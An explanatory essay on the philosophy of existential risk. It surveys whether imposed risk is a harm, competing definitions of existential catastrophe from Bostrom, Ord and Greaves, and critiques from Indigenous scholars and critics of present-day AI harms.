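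On Stefánsson's reply, risk can still be a harm, but fewer risks count as harms. The first atomic test, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk, does not, because an ideal reasoner who knew all the physics would have seen no chance of the atmosphere igniting. The philosopher John Oberdiek's view fits Bostrom's better, since it ties risk to the evidence a reasonable person would use. He thinks a risk harms people by taking away safe options, as when someone lays a trap on a path. Rowe objects that the trap makes the path unsafe, whereas a mere belief about danger does not.

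The debate is unresolved, though Finkelstein's side seems to be in the minority. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, describes the view that exposure to risk does not harm people as dominant, but argues against it and defends an account based on people's desires. Bowen, in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that a risk is in itself a loss of well-being from the claim that it has harmful consequences for the people exposed. The second claim is easier to accept, since fear of nuclear war can make people miserable even if no war comes. Rowe agrees that fear and anxiety are harms but treats them as separate from the risk.

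Rowe also thinks that Beth wrongs Adam when she pulls the trigger, even though she does not harm him. A person can therefore have a complaint about a risk without having been harmed by it. If a government recklessly built a weapon that might kill everyone, all eight billion people could have such a complaint from the day it was built. An asteroid that might hit Earth would wrong nobody, although on Stefánsson's account the risk it posed could still harm people.

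The fact that the catastrophe has not happened does not always mean that nobody has been harmed yet. In the case of pandemics, disease has already killed a great many people. If exposure to a danger is a harm, even a danger that has never injured anyone, such as an engineered virus that has never left its freezer, may have harmed people. If exposure is not a harm, the people who live near that freezer may still have been wronged, but the virus will have no victims until it escapes or until those people learn about it and become afraid.

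## Defining the catastrophe, and whether one can already have happened, 2015–2024

Bostrom defined existential risk but, as Greaves points out, never directly defined an existential catastrophe. That hardly matters for preventing one, but judging whether one has already happened requires knowing what would count. From 2015 several philosophers tried to define one, and most of their hardest cases involve people who survive the catastrophe and have to live under it.

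### Two meanings of "terminal"

Torres (2015) raised an early objection in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. Bostrom called a disaster "terminal" if it killed people or permanently and drastically reduced their quality of life. Torres argued that these are different ideas, and that the second kind of disaster is an endurable one with extra conditions. A population can endure a tyrant who never falls, for example. Only the second idea allows for survivors, so an existential catastrophe could already have happened only in that sense.

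Torres thought that people more often had extinction in mind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, described an existential risk on its website as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Later, in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres called this the "colloquial" definition and Bostrom's the "canonical" one. Torres argued that people should care about existential risk in the colloquial sense, because extinction would mean a terrible death for everyone, but had no reason to care about it in the canonical sense, which in Torres's view depends on an unappealing vision of utopia.

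The 2015 article tests both definitions with thought experiments. In one, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so this is an existential catastrophe under the colloquial definition, even though the change seems good. In the other, someone copies a religious extremist's mind into a supercomputer. The copy multiplies, and its successors become far more intelligent than people, kill all humans and prosper across the universe. Intelligent life that began on Earth has survived with its potential intact, so no existential catastrophe has occurred on a literal reading of Bostrom's definition. Torres notes that Bostrom nevertheless treats such an outcome as an existential risk.

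Torres also thought "permanent" was too strong a word. If civilization lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the disaster would not count as existential because the damage was not permanent. No fact could settle what humanity's "potential" is. An anarcho-primitivist might say that humanity would fulfill it by returning to hunting and gathering.

Torres's tentative solution was to separate a disaster's scope in space from its scope in time. The bombing of Hiroshima and Superstorm Sandy were both local disasters, but Hiroshima's effects lasted for generations, while Sandy affected one generation of New Yorkers. An existential catastrophe would be global and terminal, affect all later generations, and strike either the current population or any future population "that we care about". This deals with both thought experiments, since few people would object to having wiser descendants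 and nearly everyone would object to machines killing them. But "terminal" still has two meanings in the new definition, so the original complaint still applies.

### A dictatorship with a way out

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also published their definitions in 2015, at the Oxford institute that Bostrom had founded. They started with the simplest candidate, which defines an existential catastrophe as anything that ends the existence of our descendants. They liked its clarity and recommended that people who mean extinction say "extinction risk". But they thought this definition put the catastrophe at the wrong time in some cases.

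In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's first example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that most of the damage was done when the regime became inescapable, because extinction was then only a matter of time. Bostrom's definition matches their view, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

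Their second example is harder for Bostrom's definition to handle. A similar regime takes over, but there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe would be strange, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first example. But if humanity does escape, the loss will not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They propose to call something an existential catastrophe if it leads to "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

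Some invented numbers show how this works. Let a good future be worth 100, and let both extinction and permanent dictatorship be worth 0. Suppose that before the takeover a good future is certain, and that "a large fraction" means more than half. The regime then seizes power, leaving a 1% chance of escape. The expected value of the future is now

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

When a regime takes over, the expected value falls from 100 to 1, a loss of 99%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Years later the regime finds and closes the last way out, and the expected value falls from 1 to 0. This is also an existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the remaining expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that the story contains two existential catastrophes.

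The second loss is tiny next to the first. It qualifies only because the definition compares it with the value left at the time; measured against the original 100, closing the escape route would not count. One argument for this comparison is that 99 points had disappeared before the people living under the regime were born, so the last 1% is all the hope they have to lose.

Neither catastrophe has to kill anyone, and both harm living people. People alive when escape from the regime becomes impossible may have suffered under it all their lives. On this definition, an existential catastrophe can already have happened while people still face the risk of another.

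Harm can also come long before the catastrophe. If an oppressive world government takes over but leaves a 60% chance of escape, the takeover reduces the expected value of humanity's future from 100 to 60, and that 40% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. People might then live under the regime for decades before an event damaged humanity's prospects enough to qualify.

The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and any threshold would exclude some very large losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would remove a 1% chance of extinction through bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse at every later time. If the full future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Accepting the government is therefore the worse choice, but someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes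 would accept it.

If humanity escapes against the odds, the expected value returns from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential "eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They think Earth has probably had at least one already, the origin of life. Even after the escape, the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom had argued that humanity could never learn from an existential catastrophe, but under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition people could recover from one, study it and try to prevent the next.

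### Ord's definition and the meaning of "potential"

Ord returned to the language of potential in *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists the forms this could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, or a permanent dystopia. Ord leaves the thresholds vague, but according to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, he explicitly includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery". The takeover with a 1% chance of escape would therefore presumably count.

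Ord dates a catastrophe by its point of no return, which may come long before most of the deaths. He writes that the main existential worry about climate change is that people's actions now might make later extinction almost certain, not that humanity would die out this century. On his view, if this century's emissions made extinction in 2400 unavoidable, the catastrophe would date to this century, even though almost none of the people it killed would have been born yet.

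Ord also allows for existential catastrophes that do not look like disasters. If humanity could achieve far more than it has, anything that locked in the present state of civilization would qualify. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's life. Another of his examples is a world that never recognises some important form of harm or injustice, and so continues it forever. The victims would already be suffering, even though most people thought the world was going well. Convergence Analysis concludes that humanity's potential could, at least in theory, disappear slowly or without anyone noticing. If so, the absence of an obvious disaster does not prove that no existential catastrophe has happened.

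How much this differs from the definition by expected value depends on what "potential" means, which Ord deliberately does not specify. Greaves considers several meanings. Potential might be the value of the best future that is still possible. But then a takeover with a 1% chance of escape does no damage to it, because the best future, worth 100, is still possible. Worse, perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even extinction would then leave humanity's potential intact, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity afterward.

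Potential might instead mean how well things would probably go if humanity acted as well as it could. Ord considers this definition in a note, but Greaves thinks it excludes cases that people worry about, such as a worldwide dictatorship. A dictatorship is dangerous because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy under it. If everyone did, including the dictator, it would presumably not last long.

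Greaves thinks a sensible notion of potential has to account for how likely the good and bad futures are, which makes it equivalent to expected value. She would rather use the term "expected value" directly.

### Judging by the outcome or by the odds

Greaves published her survey of these definitions as a working paper in 2023 and in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024. She accepts that the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth is a useful concept, but wants another that also covers disasters with survivors. She mainly asks whether to define such a disaster ex post, by what happened, or ex ante, by what was likely.

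On the ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures this value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This measure excludes value that does not depend on humanity, such as the happiness of aliens who have no contact with humanity.

Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe then depends on whether the regime lasts or the 1% chance of recovery comes about. As with Bostrom's Nazi-style empire, people living in the regime's first years could not be certain which would happen. Before the takeover, they could still have estimated how likely such a regime was to last and tried to prevent it. So an existential risk depends on probabilities beforehand, even if the catastrophe is defined entirely by the outcome.

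Greaves worries mainly that this definition may include too much. Even a trivial act affects who meets whom and which children are born. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the delay might change who is born later, and one of those people might establish a permanent world dictatorship a century afterwards. Helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not necessarily wrong. This implication would not give anyone a reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing to help is just as likely to have an equally terrible result.

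One could avoid the strange result by counting only losses that an event brings about in a reasonably predictable way. But "predictable" already refers to what was likely beforehand, so Greaves thinks it may be simpler to go the whole way and define the catastrophe by lost expected value. Her versions of this definition share a formula:

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)].

Here E is the expected value in each case, and α is whatever counts as a large fraction. Greaves says that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. In the dictatorship example, extinction is worth 0 and α is one half, so the takeover qualifies because 99 is greater than 50.

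Calculating an expected value also requires probabilities, and people may disagree about them. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each outcome, whether or not that person has worked it out. These change with new information but not with the person's mood.

Greaves shows that a catastrophe cannot be defined as an event after which these probabilities become much worse. After a sudden extinction, nobody is left to have any evidence, so nobody's probabilities get worse. And a dictatorship that hid its own permanence might leave everyone reasonably optimistic.

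### A catastrophe that almost nobody knows about

Greaves develops the hidden dictatorship into a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else may rationally go on hoping until the end of history.

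The people in this story would mistakenly describe permanent dictatorship as a future risk, unaware that they were already victims of an existential catastrophe. Greaves's intuition is that even if they discovered the truth only later, the catastrophe happened when the regime took over. It is difficult to state a definition that agrees with this intuition.

The obvious way to calculate an event's effect is conditioning, which means assuming you have learned that the event happens and working out what else is then likely to be true. If people think there is a 10% chance that a regime is permanent and a 90% chance that they will overthrow it, the future has an expected value of 90 out of a possible 100. Conditional on their finding compelling evidence that the regime is permanent, that value drops almost to 0. By this method, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even though it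 did nothing to make the regime permanent.

The mistake is to confuse evidence of a bad outcome with its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two players who are psychological twins and know they think alike. If one decides to cooperate, she has good evidence that the other is cooperating too, but they have no contact and her decision does not cause his.

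Greaves therefore replaces conditioning with "counterfactual imaging", which means working out what would follow if the event happened while holding fixed any facts it would not influence. Finding evidence that a dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent. The evidence is correct in the 10% of cases where the dictatorship was already permanent, and misleading in the other 90%, where it can still fall. The expected value remains 90, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

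This assumes that the discovery has no effects of its own. If misleading evidence made the resistance give up, the dictatorship might survive when it would otherwise have fallen, and imaging would correctly show the loss. The news would also harm people by making them miserable, even if their prospects were no worse.

Greaves does not insist on her intuition about the discovery. Calling it a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to waste resources preventing it, since people cannot avoid bad news about the dictatorship without also giving up the chance of good news. She still prefers to be able to say that the discovery is only evidence.

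Imaging gives the right answer about the takeover only if the description is full enough. If the event is "a totalitarian regime takes over", and people had good reason to expect such regimes to fall nine times in ten, the expected value drops only from 100 to 90. If the event is "a totalitarian regime takes over and becomes permanent", the expected value drops to 0. Both descriptions fit the same event, but under the first it does not qualify as an existential catastrophe. Greaves has the fuller description in mind, but nobody outside the inner circle could know that it was true.

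### The problem of old catastrophes

Definitions based on evidence have a problem with catastrophes that are already known to have happened. Greaves imagines that a dictatorship became permanent in 2010, that everyone has known this ever since, and that somebody asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe. The evidence available in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and relative to 2023 it causes no loss. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

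In the earlier example, the future was worth 100 just before the takeover and 1 just after it, when there was a 1% chance of escape. Suppose the survivors apply the definition years later. Their future has an expected value of 1, and it is still 1 if they assume that the takeover happened, because they already knew that. To qualify as an existential catastrophe, the takeover would have to lower this value by more than 0.5. Assuming that it happened doesn't lower the value at all, so the takeover apparently doesn't qualify, even though it is the worst event in history.

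The answer does not change smoothly as people become better informed. The table below shows what happens if they are unsure whether a takeover has occurred, perhaps because they live somewhere remote and have heard only rumours.

| Probability that the takeover has happened | Expected value of the future | Expected value if it has happened | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 1 | 98% |
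| 90% | 10.9 | 1 | 91% |
| 99% | 1.99 | 1 | just under 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Someone who is 90% sure that the takeover has happened would call it an existential catastrophe, but her neighbour, who is 99% sure, would not. The better-informed neighbour reaches the answer that seems wrong, even though they agree about what the regime does and how likely it is to fall.

This problem arises only if a catastrophe leaves people who can ask about it, so it would never arise after an extinction. The people most likely to ask are the catastrophe's victims. This makes it the most serious difficulty with Greaves's preferred approach for the question of whether an existential catastrophe can already have harmed people. She offers several possible solutions.

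The most direct answer is that an event is a catastrophe relative to a time. After a ship has sunk, the sinking cannot make the passengers' prospects any worse, but it was still a disaster for them. Likewise, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened, but not relative to 2023. People who say in 2023 that it "was" one mean relative to that earlier time.

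This is a good reply, but it requires choosing a time. Suppose signs of a coup accumulated through 2009, so that by the last evening everyone was 99% sure it would succeed. Relative to that evening, the takeover again falls just short of the threshold. Greaves partly anticipates this, since she refers to the evidence that prevailed before the event occurred or "was determined to occur". For a sudden coup, we can easily choose a time when nobody expected it. If a regime tightened its control over fifty years, there might be no obvious date to choose, and a different choice could change the verdict.

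Greaves also points out that philosophers of science have a very similar problem. On the Bayesian view of science, evidence supports a theory if learning it makes the theory more probable. But the evidence for a theory is often already known. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's physics when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory explained the discrepancy. They could not learn it again, so by this standard it could not support Einstein's theory, but it was some of the best evidence he had. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this "problem of old evidence" in 1980. Greaves thinks it must have some adequate solution, and that a similar one will work for old catastrophes.

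On its own, this is only a promise that an answer exists. Climenhaga (2023) suggests a possible answer in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*. He argues that the probability of one statement given another is the degree to which the second supports the first, regardless of what anyone believes or already knows. He is writing about scientific reasoning, but the idea also applies to the takeover. The evidence available in 2005 supports an expected value of 100. Combined with the statement that the regime has taken over, it supports an expected value of 1. Both facts are as true in 2023 as they were in 2005, and the loss is the difference between the two expected values.

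People still have to decide what evidence to start from. If they took everything they know in 2023 and removed only the statement that a takeover occurred, they could easily infer it from the remaining thirteen years of memories, newspapers and secret police files. They have to remove all of that too, which leaves evidence much like the evidence from before the takeover. So the parallel with science supports the first reply more than it adds a new one, because it explains why using the earlier evidence is legitimate and not just a trick to get the desired result.

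The remaining option is to define the catastrophe by objective chances rather than by evidence. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two times if the objective chance of a good future falls far enough between them. The takeover reduced that chance in 2010, whatever anyone knew then or found out later. This definition handles "Secret lock-in" equally well, because the chance of freedom fell when the regime became permanent and the discovery did not lower it further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind in 2015, although they did not explain what these were.

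These chances are hard to explain if the basic laws of physics are deterministic, because the future that actually happens then had a probability of 1 from the beginning, and no event changes the chances. Greaves therefore looks to the probabilities people use when they describe the world at a larger scale. For example, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics determines every toss. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and that estimate could also be true in a deterministic world. But biology, psychology and political science might each give a different chance that a dictatorship will fall, and it is not clear which chance to use.

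Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because she finds this complication unhelpful, though she says that readers who are more troubled by old catastrophes might reasonably choose chances. Chances seem better for someone who mainly wants to know whether a catastrophe has already happened. They make the answer depend on history rather than on anyone's evidence, so two people with different information who give different answers can't both be right.

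They also allow the catastrophe to come before its first victim. If the dictators' surveillance system made their victory unavoidable five years before they took power, the existential catastrophe happened when the system was completed. The chances of a good future collapsed then, even though nobody had yet lost any freedom. Ord dates a climate disaster in a similar way.

None of these replies solves another problem that can arise after a catastrophe. The formula compares losses with the loss from extinction, which works only while humanity's future is better than extinction. Suppose a permanent dictatorship is so cruel that the future's expected value is −50, and a minor reform raises this to −40. The loss, calculated as the value before minus the value after, is −50 − (−40) = −10. The threshold is half the difference between −50 and extinction's value of 0, or −25. Since −10 is greater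 than −25, the reform counts as an existential catastrophe, although it made life better. Greaves says her definitions assume that extinction would be enormously bad, and that anyone who rejects this would need a different benchmark. Her own examples include regimes under which the assumption might stop being true.

### Why the number of deaths does not decide the matter

Under all of these definitions except extinction, an event can be an existential catastrophe while most of its victims are still alive, and an event that kills billions can fail to qualify. Suppose a war kills seven billion people and leaves a 95% chance that the survivors will rebuild and go on to a good future. On the scale used above, the expected value falls from 100 to about 95, because even seven billion deaths subtract very little from the value of the whole future. If the war kills the same number of people but leaves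 only a 5% chance of recovery, the value falls to about 5, and the war is an existential catastrophe.

Greaves considers an "intrinsicality requirement", under which only what happens within an event can make it a catastrophe. This rule would give the deaths more importance. It fits the 2004 tsunami fairly well, and it would explain why helping a stranger across the road is not a catastrophe even if it leads to a dictatorship. But Greaves rejects the rule because most of the loss in an existential catastrophe comes afterwards, so it would exclude extinction, population collapse and permanent dictatorship, which are the standard examples. She also doubts the rule for ordinary disasters. The COVID-19 pandemic killed people directly but may also have harmed education and the economy for years, and it seems reasonable to count those effects when judging how bad it was.

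Greaves's preferred definition keeps expected value, evidential probabilities and imaging, and adds that the loss must be permanent. She describes permanence as a reduction in expected welfare across the whole of humanity's possible future. If "permanent" meant that humanity never recovers, it would cause the same problem here as it did in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second example. On Greaves's reading, a takeover with a 1% chance of escape qualifies from the start, because people can expect every later century to be worse than it would have been. If they do escape, she would describe the sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

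Greaves introduces the condition of permanence with a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the total expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200. The loss of value could be as great as in an extinction, so a definition based only on expected value would count the case as an existential catastrophe. The permanence condition excludes it, although it has more victims than any extinction could kill. Greaves suggests excluding such cases because the dangers people actually worry about are not like this, and a narrower definition helps them concentrate on those dangers. Her reason is not that the torture would matter less than the loss of the future.

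## The objection that the catastrophe has already come for some peoples, 2020–2023

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves ask what happens to humanity as a whole. In the early 2020s, several scholars objected that some peoples had already lost most of their members, their land and their way of life. Others objected that AI researchers were worrying about extinction while existing AI systems were hurting people. Some critics think the definition of existential risk is wrong, some think people apply it in a biased way, and some accept the definition but think it unjust to put existential risks first. A reply to one of these claims may not answer the others.

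### Genocide and the word "existential"

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods criticize Bostrom's definition of existential risk. They point out that under it genocide is "by definition not an existential risk", because it destroys one people but leaves humanity alive. They think this threshold is too high to be useful. They also say the definition comes "dangerously close to rationalizing" the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that some part of humanity would survive.

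However, Bostrom did consider genocide. His grid has a cell for the destruction of a people, in the same column as existential risk. Excluding genocide from the narrower term "existential risk" need not imply that it is minor, just as a doctor who says that a heart attack is not an infectious disease is not calling it mild. Schuster and Woods do have good reason to find Bostrom's remark about "ripples" callous, but he could delete it without changing the definition.

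Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets Bostrom's definition, which includes permanent damage to humanity's potential. They say that people who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by eliminating some ways of being human. They cite the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself". This application of the definition is partly right. Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if a genocidal regime conquered the world and could never be overthrown, but the regimes Arendt was writing about fell.

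The loss of a people is permanent even if the regime that killed them falls. Whether it also drastically reduces humanity's potential depends on how much of that potential lies in the variety of human cultures. The activist Winona LaDuke, whom Schuster and Woods quote, wrote that over 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere. If there were once 5,000 such nations (an invented figure), and the whole value of humanity's future lay in having all of them, each counting equally, losing 2,000 would destroy 40% of that value. No single genocide would come near a threshold of one half, but the loss of another 501 nations would take the total past it. Few people hold such an extreme view, but the definition leaves open what makes the future valuable, and therefore whether the destruction of many peoples could add up to an existential catastrophe.

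Schuster and Woods also argue that if people can deliberately destroy a whole people, nothing in human nature prevents them from doing worse. Researchers who estimate how likely humanity is to destroy itself should therefore want to know how genocides happen, and Schuster and Woods accuse them of ignoring the subject. This criticism doesn't depend on any flaw in the definition of existential risk. In 2013 Bostrom had complained that an academic database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Human extinction still had far fewer papers than dung beetles, as Bostrom had complained, but a large literature on mass killing was available.

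In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a later chapter, Schuster and Woods find it strange that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means. Philosophers such as Kierkegaard, Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon wrote about existence as the lived experience of mortal people who have bodies and depend on one another. In this sense existence is always precarious, and more so for people whom others treat as inferior. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only if it means confronting concrete suffering, such as the effects of colonialism and racism.

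Existential risk in this sense has had victims for as long as there have been people. But this is a different meaning of "existential" from Bostrom's, so it doesn't show that his is mistaken. This sense is also so broad that people would need another term for a danger to everyone at once.

### Peoples who describe themselves as living after an apocalypse

Some Indigenous writers place the catastrophe in their peoples' past. *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019), by the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, describes how the United States forced some Potawatomi in the nineteenth century to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adjust rapidly to a completely different ecosystem and climate. Whyte concludes that the Indigenous peoples of North America have already been through at least one human-caused ecological catastrophe. In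 the For The Wild podcast interview *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, he said that his ancestors would have seen today's landscape as a dystopia as extreme as those in many Hollywood films.

Writers of fiction and criticism use similar language. MediaCommons' *On Indigenous Futurism* quotes the novelist Rebecca Roanhorse, who argues that Indigenous people have survived the apocalypse and stand with one foot in "the darkness that ended our world" and the other in hope. Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism* credits the scholar Grace Dillon with the term "Indigenous futurisms". Dillon writes of adapting to a "post–Native Apocalypse world". *On Wor(l)ds and Pandemics* applies the idea to disease and argues that smallpox was a global pandemic from the point of view of the Taino, the first Indigenous society to face the European invasion, because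 it wiped out their world.

This objection doesn't require a new definition of existential risk. Whyte objects to describing climate change as unprecedented. In a passage that Schuster and Woods quote, he writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured, under colonialism, what many non-Indigenous people dread most about it: ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crash, relocation and cultural disintegration. Schuster and Woods use this point against Bostrom's claim that human beings first created an existential risk in 1945. But the two claims can both be true, since colonists destroyed whole peoples long before physicists working on the atomic bomb first had reason to ask whether a weapon might kill everyone on Earth.

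Bostrom's grid does not fit these histories well, though. The Potawatomi still exist, so in his terms the forced move was presumably endurable for them as a people and terminal only for anyone who died on the way. Many of their descendants might find the word "endurable" grotesque. They might also reject "terminal", since Roanhorse and Dillon both stress that Indigenous people survived and have a future.

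Because these apocalypses left survivors, they resemble the collapse of a civilization more than extinction. Bostrom argued that societies are badly prepared for existential risks because they have never witnessed such a disaster. That is plainly true of extinction, but some peoples have lived for generations with the consequences of a collapse, and other societies could learn from them. In *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016), Whyte describes Indigenous conservationists who try to sustain particular plants and animals that their communities have depended on for generations. They learn from those relationships and adapt them to the environmental destruction that settlers caused. Such knowledge might help the survivors of a global collapse, although they could not count on help from an undamaged society elsewhere. This criticism concerns whose experience researchers consult, so giving genocide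 its own cell in the grid does not answer it.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, ask whose world scientists, political scientists and journalists expect to end in their popular works on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological apocalypse. They argue that the concern these works express for the future in general is really a concern with "securing white futures". They contrast these works with the more just futures that Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour have imagined.

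A charge about motives cannot show that the definition is wrong. An event that killed everyone would also kill the peoples who have already survived one apocalypse, and they have at least as much reason as anyone to want to prevent it. The charge has more force against the other half of the definition, on the loss of humanity's potential, because someone has to decide which futures are good. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could cause extinction, notes that critics find Bostrom's idea of a desirable future heavily influenced by transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and doubt that most people alive would share it. A people who wanted to live in small communities with little new technology might welcome a future that Bostrom would call permanent stagnation. Torres's anarcho-primitivist raised the same difficulty, which nobody has yet solved.

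Political theorists also disagree about whether it is wise to think in terms of apocalypse. *Apocalypse from Below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among the writers who fear that such thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis. Other theorists have recently tried to reclaim the idea.

### Hazards from AI in the Global South

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a series of essays offering alternative accounts of common terms in the field. In the essay on existential risk, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argue that poorer countries may already face economic, military and environmental hazards from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the dangers of superintelligence. In their view, what counts as an existential risk depends on both the hazard and how exposed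 and vulnerable a population is.

Their military example is partly autonomous weapons used in the Middle East and Africa, including some that a United Nations panel said had attacked retreating forces in Libya. The economic danger is that AI will replace workers in countries with weak social safety nets. They cite a press report that call centres used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the COVID-19 pandemic and almost 25% by early 2021. They also expect AI to increase mining and electronic waste, much of which ends up in poorer countries.

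These are serious harms, but the evidence does not show that they are as great as the destruction of humanity. Losing a job can ruin a family, but the chatbot figures don't measure how many people lost their livelihoods or their lives. One of the cited reports on civilian casualties, from 2012, concerned drones, which human operators flew by remote control. The claim about moral significance is easier to defend. Someone who thinks that people have stronger duties to the living than to possible future generations could consider present harms at least as important as a small chance of extinction.

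Singh and Vale also appeal to Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation", which he counts as an existential catastrophe. They say it should include a humanity that escaped hostile superintelligence at the cost of ecological collapse and widespread misery. It could, if humanity had reached technological maturity and the misery could never end. Bostrom gives a similar example of a miserable population in a wrecked ecosystem, so here Singh and Vale are applying his definition rather than rejecting it. The present harms they describe would belong to such a catastrophe only if they became permanent. Singh and Vale also suggest that many smaller social harms could together pose an existential risk, which other researchers have since examined in detail.

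They are less fair to Bostrom when they equate technological maturity with the endless accumulation of capital. He defines it by productivity and control over nature, which a society could have without capitalism. But a people who valued restraint towards nature would be unlikely to accept his definition as a neutral measure of human progress.

### Harms from AI systems already in use

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people had signed it by the end of the week. Three days after the letter appeared, the DAIR Institute (2023) published a reply by the scholars who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. They said the letter ignored harms that companies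 were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

The statement mainly complains about priority and does not discuss the definition of existential risk. It also makes a factual claim, that the "powerful digital minds" in the letter are imaginary. If that is true, spending money on them is a waste whatever one thinks about justice, but if such minds are possible, the complaint about priority needs a separate argument. The two claims often appear together. Bender and Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, also describe wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as the real threat from AI and the destruction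 of humanity as an imagined one.

Of these texts, the DAIR Institute statement comes closest to charging that people who warn of catastrophe assume there are no victims yet. The open letter had listed eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic". The statement replies in a footnote that eugenics is a real and harmful practice that began in the nineteenth century and continues today. The statement is right that "potentially" is a poor word for something that has already ruined so many lives. But a practice that has had many victims, such as smoking, can still threaten more, so the phrase does not prove that the letter assumed eugenics had harmed nobody.

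The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial analysis software, writes that "x-risk" makes her think of people whom AI is harming now and people at risk of such harm (*We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, 2023, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*). Her examples include faulty software that leads the police to an innocent person and a self-driving car that fails to track a pedestrian. She says people are "excoded" when, for example, a clinical algorithm rules out a life-saving organ transplant or a screening program keeps them from renting a home. She also draws on the sociologist Johan Galtung's idea of structural violence, in which institutions harm people by preventing them from meeting basic needs, and writes that AI systems "can kill us slowly". She repeated the point to IEEE Spectrum (2024) when an interviewer asked about superintelligence.

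Buolamwini applies the term to individuals rather than humankind. In Bostrom's classification, a patient who dies for want of a transplant has suffered a disaster that is personal in scope and terminal in intensity. His definition excludes this death from existential risk for the same reason that it excludes genocide, which does not imply that the death matters little. Buolamwini is using a familiar word to draw attention to neglected people, and readers can agree with her about them while keeping Bostrom's meaning.

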